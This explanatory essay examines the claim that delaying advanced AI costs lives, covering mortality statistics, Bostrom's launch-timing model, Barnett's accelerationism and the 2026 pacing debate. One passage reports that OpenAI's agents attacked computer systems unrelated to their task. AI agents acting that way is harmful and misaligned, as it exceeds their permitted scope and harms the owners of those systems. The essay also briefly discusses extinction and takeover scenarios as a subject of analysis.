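# The humanitarian cost of delaying advanced AI: deaths and suffering that earlier AI might prevent

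## What it means to say that delaying AI costs lives

Some people argue that delaying advanced artificial intelligence leads to deaths that could have been prevented. They expect such AI to speed up medical research and economic growth, and they point out that people keep dying of disease, old age and poverty in the meantime. They often make this argument in reply to calls for a pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Many who want a pause worry about extinction risk, the probability that advanced AI kills everyone.

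The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is replying in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely, because he thinks his reasoning works wherever one draws the line.

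The argument has three premises:

1. Tens of millions of people die every year, many of them from causes that better technology could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would bring that technology into use sooner than human researchers could without it.
3. If advanced AI comes a year later, the technology comes later too.

The delay cost of a beneficial technology is the deaths and suffering that happen because it arrives later than it could have. If it arrives a year later, some people die who would otherwise have lived.

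Someone could accept all three premises and this conclusion, yet still favor a pause if it improved safety enough. The second premise also depends on AI not causing a catastrophe before it can speed up medical progress.

### Who dies now, and of what

The number of deaths is fairly well known. According to the United Nations figures that Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) keep up to date in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, about 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. That is about 173,000 deaths a day, or two every second. The 2025 figure is a projection because the UN's estimates stop at 2023. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* lists the next update for July 2027.

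Other estimates are slightly lower. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), part of the Global Burden of Disease study, puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million, or about 165,000 a day. *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (World Health Organization, 2026) gives 61 million for the same year. Bostrom's round figure of 170,000 a day is close to these. All of these figures count baseline deaths, meaning everyone who dies as things stand, whether or not AI could have saved them.

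Causes of death are much less certain. Countries reported a cause for only about a third of deaths in 2023, and only about a fifth had coded data that WHO considers meaningful. Statisticians have to estimate the rest with models.

The share of deaths due to aging depends on what one counts. The science writer Andrew Steele, in *Are we really doomed to grow old and die?*, attributes over two-thirds of deaths to aging, or more than 100,000 a day. He uses an older total of 150,000 deaths a day; two-thirds of the UN's current figure would be about 115,000. According to WHO's *The Global Health Observatory*, noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes killed over 43 million people in 2021, three-quarters of all deaths not related to the pandemic. But not all such deaths are aging-related, and about 18 million of those who died were under 70.

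Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, tried to identify aging-related diseases statistically. They grouped 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which each does the most harm, and called a disease aging-related if its burden keeps rising with age. Fewer than half of noncommunicable diseases met that definition. The aging-related group made up just over two-fifths of the global disease burden in 2023, up from about a quarter in 1990. The 2023 share is well below Steele's two-thirds, but the two figures measure different things. Disease burden counts years of healthy life lost, so a baby's death adds far more to it than the death of an 85-year-old. For a simple count of deaths, two-thirds is probably the better guide.

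In the Global Burden of Disease figures, the age group with the most deaths was babies under one in 1950 and is now people aged 80 to 84. But 4.9 million children still died before their fifth birthday in 2024, about 13,000 a day, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Of these children, 2.3 million were newborns, and 58 percent died in sub-Saharan Africa.

The first premise doesn't fit child deaths well. WHO judges that proven, cheap measures and access to decent health care would prevent most of them, so a missing invention is not the main obstacle. AI could still help, for instance by making care cheaper or families richer, but that is a different claim from saying that it would discover a cure.

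The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day, or one person in ten. That share has not changed since 2019. The Bank projects that the number of people below this line will be higher in 2030 than it is today unless income per person grows faster.

### Medicine, slower aging and economic growth

Advanced AI might reduce these numbers through better treatments for particular diseases, treatments that slow aging, or economic growth. People who make the argument often fail to distinguish these, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

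Medicine is the most familiar way that AI might save lives. Bostrom imagines regrowing the neurons that a patient with Alzheimer's disease has lost, and cancer therapies that destroy every tumor cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. Ashwin and colleagues calculated that eliminating every aging-related disease would raise global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to a little over 90, which puts a rough ceiling on what such cures could achieve. (Eliminating the diseases that mainly strike infants would add 3.3 years.) That is a huge gain, but it would not end death from old age, because old people would remain vulnerable to infections and other causes outside the aging-related group.

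Slowing aging would mean treating the process that makes old bodies vulnerable. The economist Kevin Kuruc and the philosopher David Manley make the case for trying in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*. They argue that senescence, the biological deterioration that comes with age, causes most of the world's death and chronic disease, even in the least developed regions. Cells accumulate damage faster than the body repairs it, and the damage raises the risk of cancer, heart disease, dementia and fatal infection all at once. Rates of aging differ enormously between species, and the drug rapamycin has extended healthy life in mice by 25 percent, so the rate is evidently not fixed. It is unclear whether anyone can do the same for humans, or how soon. Kuruc and Manley say the research is too young for anybody to judge how hard the problem is.

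The paper expects treatments for aging to come eventually, so it treats extra research as bringing the date forward and estimates the value of each additional year of having the treatment. For a treatment that postponed decline by 20 years, it estimates a gain of more than 50 percent in annual income per person, plus another 30 percent or more for the value of the longer lives themselves. This is also an estimate of what would be lost with each year of delay. The figures need some caution because about half of the income gain comes from an assumption that larger populations are more productive per head. That is much more debatable than the source of the other half, a smaller share of people too old to work.

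Economic growth is the least direct way AI could save lives. Richer families can buy more food and better care, and richer governments can pay for clinics and clean water. Growth would also relieve much suffering that doesn't appear in death statistics. But it has these effects only if the money reaches poor people, mostly through wages. The World Bank estimates that raising the earnings of poor workers toward those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half. An AI boom that didn't raise those earnings would help poor people much less.

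### The comparison with what would have happened otherwise

A delay cost is a kind of opportunity cost, which is what one gives up by choosing one option over another. The claim is that some people who die of heart disease during a pause in AI development would have survived without the pause, even though the pause did not cause their disease. Assessing this claim requires comparing what happens with a pause to what happens without one, when only one of the two can be observed.

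Suppose that AI-designed treatments would prevent ten million deaths a year from the start of 2040, and that a pause delays them until the start of 2041. Ten million people then die during 2040 whom the treatments would have kept alive. From 2041 the treatments are in use with or without the pause, so the pause results in ten million additional deaths, even though roughly 60 million or more people would die in a typical year. Multiplying 170,000 deaths a day by the number of days in a pause assumes that AI would prevent every death from the first day. The preventable share, meaning the fraction of deaths that AI would prevent once its benefits are in use, needs separate evidence.

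The example leaves out that medicine can only postpone death. A treatment that rescues a newborn may add seventy years of life, while one that rescues a frail 90-year-old may add two. Many analysts therefore count life-years, where one life-year is a year of life for one person. Some also weight each year by its quality, which gives the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY.

How near AGI is also affects whom a delay would harm. In the example, moving the starting date from 2040 to 2041 leads to ten million more deaths, and moving it from 2090 to 2091 would lead to about as many if nothing else had changed. But by 2090 most of today's adults will be dead with or without a pause, and many of those the delay harms will be people not yet born. Bostrom begins with a simple case in which the world could launch superintelligence immediately, so everyone harmed by waiting is alive now. The further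 off AGI is, the less that case resembles the actual choice.

Both histories should also include ordinary progress. Deaths of children under five have fallen by more than half since 2000 without AGI. Advanced AI will have fewer deaths left to prevent if medicine and incomes keep improving without it, and more if they stall. The World Bank makes this kind of comparison when it calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling at its pace of 2000 to 2013, though no one could identify those people.

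### The precedent of slow drug approval

Economists had a similar argument about medicines decades ago. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law's net harm to consumers was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* blamed the FDA's requirements for a "drug lag", in which new drugs reached Americans later than patients in comparable countries, but noted that the agency's defenders dispute the size of the effect. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), writes that the people whom earlier approval would have saved lie in an "invisible graveyard", and that failing to see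 it biases decisions toward delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* attributes this bias to news coverage. When a bad drug makes a child ill, television crews film him in hospital and officials take the blame, but reporters rarely cover the deaths from delay. Tabarrok thought that the pandemic had changed this, and in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) he cites a *New York Times* column attacking the FDA's slowness over home tests. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the 1962 law a worse tragedy than thalidomide itself. These are all critics of the FDA, and their claims alone do not settle how many people the lag killed. Their point about unseen victims applies reasonably well to AI, but the comparison is poor when it comes to the risk of approving something too early, because regulators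 can withdraw a harmful drug, while an extinction caused by AI would be irreversible.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom likens building AGI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient has a small chance of dying each day without the operation, and the chances add up. The operation might kill him, or it might give him many years of better health. The comparison shows that waiting is also dangerous, unlike some writers' comparison to Russian roulette, a game that one can simply refuse to play. But unlike a patient who consents to his own operation, whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

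How the risks compare depends partly on who "everybody" includes. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Bostrom adopts a version that counts only people alive now, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless something changes. On the impersonal view, good lives that could exist in the future also count. Philosophers disagree about which view is right. If future lives count, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the lives of the 8.2 billion people alive now. Even the possibility of saving many more lives later could then justify a delay that leads to millions of deaths today.

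## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster, or at least oppose slowing it down. Some of them base their argument on the benefits to people who are already alive. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects AI to bring billions of living people faster medical progress, much higher incomes and a wider range of products. He thinks these benefits largely justify speeding up AI development.

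Barnett is arguing against longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, and in particular against an older essay by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom reasoned there that a surviving humanity could settle space and eventually number far more than 10^23 people. Even a minuscule cut in the chance of extinction would then be worth more than saving billions of lives through faster technology. (His 2026 paper is much closer to Barnett's position.)

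### Effects that people can predict

Barnett first argues that nobody can foresee the effects of a policy over billions of years. Researchers have plenty of data on housing, yet they still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Hardly anyone would accept a catastrophic war because of benefits calculated over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no reason to judge AI by a different standard. He says his most important objection to Bostrom is that AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilization and might settle space. This objection matters mainly to people who count future lives.

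Extinction risk still matters under the principle of relying on predictable effects, because AI killing 8.2 billion people in the next few decades would be a near-term effect. Barnett calls such an outcome an absolute disaster. But the principle stops the lives of future generations from outweighing everything else.

The limit on prediction is also a problem for Barnett's own side, which relies on forecasting a cure for aging from technology that doesn't exist yet. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, objected that one can't plead ignorance about the harms of AI and then take its benefits for granted. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, broadly agrees with Barnett but thinks that the limit depends more on how much the world changes than on how many years pass. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, people might be able to see only years ahead instead of decades, which would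 make the medical forecasts less reliable too.

Guthmann added that some very long-range predictions are easier than others. An observer five million years ago could not have described modern life but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate chimpanzees. Barnett's principle is a fair reason to distrust calculations involving 10^23 people, but a weaker reason to be confident about what AI will do in the next twenty years, whether good or bad.

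### An AI able to kill everyone could also cure aging

Nearly every account of how AI might cause extinction assumes that the AI is extraordinarily capable. Barnett gives the example of Yudkowsky's scenario in which AI quickly develops molecular nanotechnology (engineered molecular-scale machinery) that matches or surpasses living things. Barnett argues that technology this powerful could also cure aging or make billions of people rich.

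If AI is powerful enough to be as dangerous as some people fear, then delaying a safe version of it would probably allow a great deal of preventable death and suffering. This is a good answer to anyone who fears superintelligence but doubts that it would do much for medicine.

But the argument leaves out which outcome is more likely. Barnett writes that people could direct such technology toward cures "just as easily" as toward destruction, which a commenter called Aaron considered a massive overstatement. Curing aging is a narrow goal, whereas an AI pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale might destroy humanity as a side effect. Toby Tremlett raised the possibility that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI was advanced enough to run itself. He thought this was unlikely to cause extinction, but AI would then be able to kill on a huge scale without being able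 to cure aging.

### Safety through use, and the coercion that caution requires

Barnett doubts that halting development would make AI much safer. He says that aircraft, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found problems, and fixed them in later versions. A halt would mostly interrupt that process. AI may not follow the same pattern, however, because nobody could fix a fault that had killed everyone.

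Barnett also rejects the idea that society should be cautious by default when the stakes are high. He can't find a historical case in which that rule clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialize slowly under extensive controls. He argues that society-wide caution usually requires regulation from above, which means coercing people who want to experiment. He prefers a presumption of liberty, because the freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty and lengthened their lives.

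The point about coercion is partly right, because although a company can slow its own work voluntarily, an industry-wide slowdown would probably need governments to enforce it. However, a presumption of liberty is strongest when people risk only their own lives, and whoever builds a dangerous AI risks everyone's. The Industrial Revolution is also a poor test, because few people would say it could have ended the human species.

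The commenter titotal asked how fast Barnett thinks AI should go, but the essay doesn't give a speed. If each year of delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, the argument supports going faster than today as well as refusing to slow down. As titotal noted, people adapt less easily to a technology that changes very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's claim that society makes technology safe by gaining experience with it.

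### Barnett's two trade-offs

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because "nearly a billion" people would die of disease and age-related decline when faster medical progress might have saved them.

An estimate of a billion deaths in ten years is too high. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, which comes to about 62 million a year, or 620 million in a decade. The yearly figure will probably rise as the world's population ages, but it would have to average 100 million to reach a billion in ten years. If about two-thirds of deaths are due to aging, as Steele estimates, aging accounts for a little over 400 million of the decade's deaths.

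The correction alone doesn't change Barnett's conclusion. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million expected deaths. The table compares the lives saved by lower risk with the lives lost to delay, first assuming that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrives, and then assuming that it would prevent one in ten.

| Trade-off | Expected deaths avoided through lower extinction risk | Deaths from delay if AI would prevent all deaths | Deaths from delay if AI would prevent one in ten |
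|---|---|---|---|
| One year of delay for ten points | 820 million | 62 million | 6 million |
| Ten years of delay for one point | 82 million | 620 million | 62 million |

The one-year delay is clearly worthwhile whether AI would prevent all deaths or only a tenth of them. The ten-year delay is slightly worthwhile if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, breaks even at about 13 percent, and is a bad choice if AI would prevent all of them. Barnett's refusal therefore depends on the share of deaths AI would prevent, which his essay doesn't estimate.

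These sums give every death equal weight. Counting life-years instead would probably favor caution somewhat, because the average person alive is much younger than the average person who dies. A cure for aging would complicate this, since even a very old patient might then gain many years.

The same arithmetic gives a break-even risk reduction, which is how much a year of delay must lower extinction risk for its benefit to equal its harm. If AI would prevent every death, the figure is about three-quarters of a percentage point per year. Barnett's examples work out at ten points per year and a tenth of a point per year, which are easy cases because they are well above and well below that figure, with the hard cases in between.

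Barnett favors acceleration because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and delay would not meaningfully lower the risk. Some of his readers are even more confident, including Grilo, who put the probability of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Removing a risk that small would save about 820 lives in expectation, roughly the number of people who die every seven minutes. On that estimate, almost no pause could be worthwhile, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and believes a year of work could halve it should favor a one-year pause.

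### Whether slowing AI is a form of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He believes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been blocked "a form of murder."

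Andreessen's word "murder" is wrong if taken literally, because murder is intentional killing and people who want to slow AI don't intend anyone to die of cancer. But he could drop the word and still hold them responsible for the deaths.

The usual defense of delay relies on the distinction between killing and letting die. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull him out, and slowing research looks more like failing to rescue someone. When a patient dies of cancer, people blame the cancer, not whoever slowed the research. People sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or the agency that turned down her grant application.

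A reasonable answer to this defense is that the scientist and the agency only decline to help, while a government that enforces a pause stops other people from helping. If a regulator forbids a company to sell a drug that works, the disease still kills the patient, but the regulator does seem partly responsible, much as a gunman would be if he kept a surgeon from operating. Critics of the FDA's slowness have this kind of case in mind.

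Pausing AI development is only partly like blocking the drug. Trials have shown that the drug works, and doctors could name the patients who need it, but the cures that a pause would delay don't exist yet and would depend on later discoveries, trials and decisions by many other people. This makes the number of deaths uncertain, but it doesn't remove the responsibility. A regulator who blocked a thousand promising drugs could be fairly sure that some would have worked.

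A regulator who blocks a drug on good evidence that it might kill other patients has not wronged anyone, even if the drug later proves safe. Supporters of a pause believe they are in the same position. Whether they deserve blame depends on how well founded their fear is, so accusing them of murder can't settle the dispute about extinction risk.

The distinction between killing and letting die gives some support to caution. A company whose AI killed people would have done something to them without their consent, while a pause would at most keep people from being saved. Someone who thinks killing is worse should therefore want the expected benefits of AI to exceed the expected deaths by a wide margin. If there is no moral difference, we can compare the numbers directly, and calling one side's deaths murder doesn't change those numbers.

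Fortune (2023) responded to the manifesto by asking about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. In a reply to one of his commenters, Barnett says he expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health than specialized tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system used in biology, because medical progress depends on the whole economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners relied on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. If he is right, a pause on general-purpose systems would delay cures even if it exempted specialized medical tools.

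### The argument in the debate of late 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, that is the ten-year delay in Barnett's example, although the group hopes to gain much more than one percentage point of safety. Later that month, over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

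A Noahpinion blog post responding to the letter warned that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly", since AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labor. It treated those losses as one consideration to weigh against the risks. Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, tried to reassure critics in remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He said that he and most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. That answers the fear of stagnation, but the slowdown would still delay AI's benefits if AI would otherwise have advanced faster.

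Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that delay harms people but wants to slow down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits. But he had become worried because AI was speeding up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. (Barnett, writing months before that incident, had cited the good behavior of current models as a reason for confidence.) Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk. This is the same kind of trade-off that Barnett would accept, though Amodei doesn't quantify the reduction.

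In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a slower pace of AI development and said the cost would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But in October he resisted Anthropic's call for slower development. The risks he had in mind were misuse, scams and hacks, according to Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026) describes the benefits as broad, including widespread public access. Altman was arguing for tolerating some harm in return for these benefits, not claiming that people would die during a delay.

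Other prominent opponents of a slowdown used different arguments. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reported. His adviser David Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that halting could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

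At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons included the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The AI Futures Project replied the next day with Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and said that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

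Some of the disagreement is about whether a pause would end on time. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that recent progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive after a pause. It concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because without it everyone dies anyway. Earlier in November, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* that a stop was unlikely to last extremely long, since people would hardly forget such a useful technology. She compared the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you could never get warm again.

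Grace is probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely, but a pause could still overrun by years. If a planned one-year pause turned into ten years of delay, it would have to lower extinction risk by about 7.5 percentage points to break even, again assuming that AI would prevent every death. Grace also calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. That is plausible if extinction risk is high or future lives count, but much less plausible to someone who thinks the risk is low and counts only people alive today.

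## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. The results don't apply to anyone who also cares about future generations.

Bostrom's models quantify his surgery analogy. The operation stands for the launch of superintelligence, the heart disease for ordinary mortality, and the better surgeon who may be available next year for progress in AI safety. Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, although he accepts that the real process may be gradual.

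### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

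If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97.1%.

Some readers took this to mean that a 97 percent extinction risk would be acceptable. Bostrom replied that this reading was highly misleading, because the model calculates only the effect on average life expectancy and leaves out much else that matters. The misunderstanding is partly his fault, since the paper's table of these thresholds has "Acceptable AI-risk" in its title.

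The threshold is much lower if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 percent. The choice between launching superintelligence and never building it is also artificial, since even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to Bostrom to favor building it eventually.

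### How long to wait for safer AI

In the next model, the launch happens t years from now. Until then, each person's annual chance of dying (the mortality hazard) is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, it drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. Extinction risk starts at p₀, and safety research lowers it by a fraction g each year. If g is 10 percent, a risk of 20 percent falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. The risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

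A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that the launch succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow.

At the best launch time, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers E(t), so its derivative is zero. Differentiating and canceling the common factors leaves

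p₀(m₀ + r)e^(−rt) = m₀ − m₁

and solving for t gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any wait lowers life expectancy.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 1.07, and the best wait is 0.67 years, or about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent instead, the expression is 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years. But if a 50 percent risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the expression is 0.72, so it is best to launch now.

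Waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in the meantime, which here is 2.5 percent. This is why it can be better to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk but wait at 20 percent. Lowering the risk from 50 to 45 percent raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative increase of 10 percent, so waiting is clearly better. Lowering it from 50 to 49.5 percent gives a relative increase of only 1 percent, which is too small to justify waiting. Lowering it from 20 to 18 percent raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a relative increase of 2.5 percent, so the gain and the loss are almost equal from the start.

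The table gives the best wait for a wider range of assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
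| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4, but a commenter noticed the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting makes the launch hardly any safer, and people die in the meantime. When it is very fast, researchers remove most of the risk within a year or two, so waiting longer adds little safety. The best launch date is latest between these extremes, when the risk is high and research lowers it steadily but slowly.

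Bostrom says he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Raising it to a million years would shorten the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years, because once the potential gain in lifespan is very large, the best wait depends mainly on the chance of living to receive it. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the eight-month wait would become almost 11 years.

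Bostrom cites a simpler 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. The mathematics is nearly the same, but Binder's background risk is human extinction, while Bostrom's is the death of an individual, which is far more likely in any given year. If safety research lowers AI risk by 10 percent a year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, Binder's rule is to launch once the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula allows a launch at about 19 percent.

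### A more realistic death rate

A hazard of 2.5 percent means that one person in forty dies each year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, or roughly 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people. Over ten years, 22 percent of people would die in the model, compared with less than 8 percent at today's rate. The model correctly assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, but it spreads deaths evenly over time. Most people are young or middle-aged and will probably die decades from now, so the model's figure is too high.

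Putting 0.75 percent into the formula changes all three worked examples:

- For a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait goes from eight months to about 11 years.
- For a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, it goes from 9.4 years to about 20.
- For a 50 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year, it is no longer best to launch now, but to wait about 26 years.

These waits are too long because they assume a constant death rate of 0.75 percent a year, at which people would live another 133 years on average without superintelligence. The people alive today are a fixed group, so their death rate will rise as they age. A rough compromise is to start at 0.75 percent and multiply the rate by 1.037 each year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The best wait in the first example is then about eight years, still twelve times as long as Bostrom's.

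The correction has a large effect because this example was close to breaking even. With Bostrom's death rate and a 20 percent risk, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, and the safety research lowers it by two points in its first year. With today's death rate, the delay breaks even with a reduction of only about 0.6 points.

The exact date matters less than these changes suggest. In Bostrom's version of the example, waiting five years instead of eight months would lower life expectancy by only about 2 percent. Someone unsure of the assumptions could therefore wait a few years without losing much life expectancy.

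### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how people value the years they might gain. The table shows the same three examples with his original death rate. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
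| Discounting future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

A discount rate of 3 percent means that people care 3 percent less about a year of life for each year it lies in the future. This is pure impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At this rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33, and the 40 years that people have anyway are worth 18, so the ratio between them falls from 35 to less than 2. In the choice between launching now and never, discounting alone lowers the threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent.

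Making life after the launch better instead shortens the best wait, because waiting then postpones an improvement for everyone, including people who would have survived the wait. It can also reverse the effect of discounting. Impatient people wait longer in the basic model, but if life after the launch would be twice as good, they want to reach it sooner. In that case, with a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

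A better life can justify only so much risk. With 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34 percent. Above that level, a short wait would improve the odds of reaching that future enough to outweigh the loss from the delay.

The death rate also matters less when lives improve. At a 20 percent risk, with 3 percent discounting and life twice as good, using the more realistic, rising death rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting about two years. Bostrom's case for an early launch is therefore stronger when it includes a large improvement in everyone's life than when it relies only on preventing deaths.

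Finally, many people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before. He values x years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and takes γ = 0.26 as a typical value from studies of how people trade off length of life. This is fairly mild caution, since a person with these preferences would accept the coin flip if winning multiplied their remaining life by a little over two and a half.

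Most people may be much more cautious than that. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom's paper measures well-being instead of what people want, and that it never mentions consent. Patients accept operations with risks of that size for much smaller gains, so people's first reaction to the question may not be reliable. But the studies behind γ concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same number describes how people would value centuries of life.

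Even with this caution included, the model allows very dangerous launches. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research lowers it by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 21 percent.

### A pause after AGI exists

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom then separates the time needed to develop AGI from a pause between having it and using it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later, as the easiest improvements run out.

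In Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months after AGI arrives, and at 25 percent a year for the following year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. Nearly half the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years. At the 5 percent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

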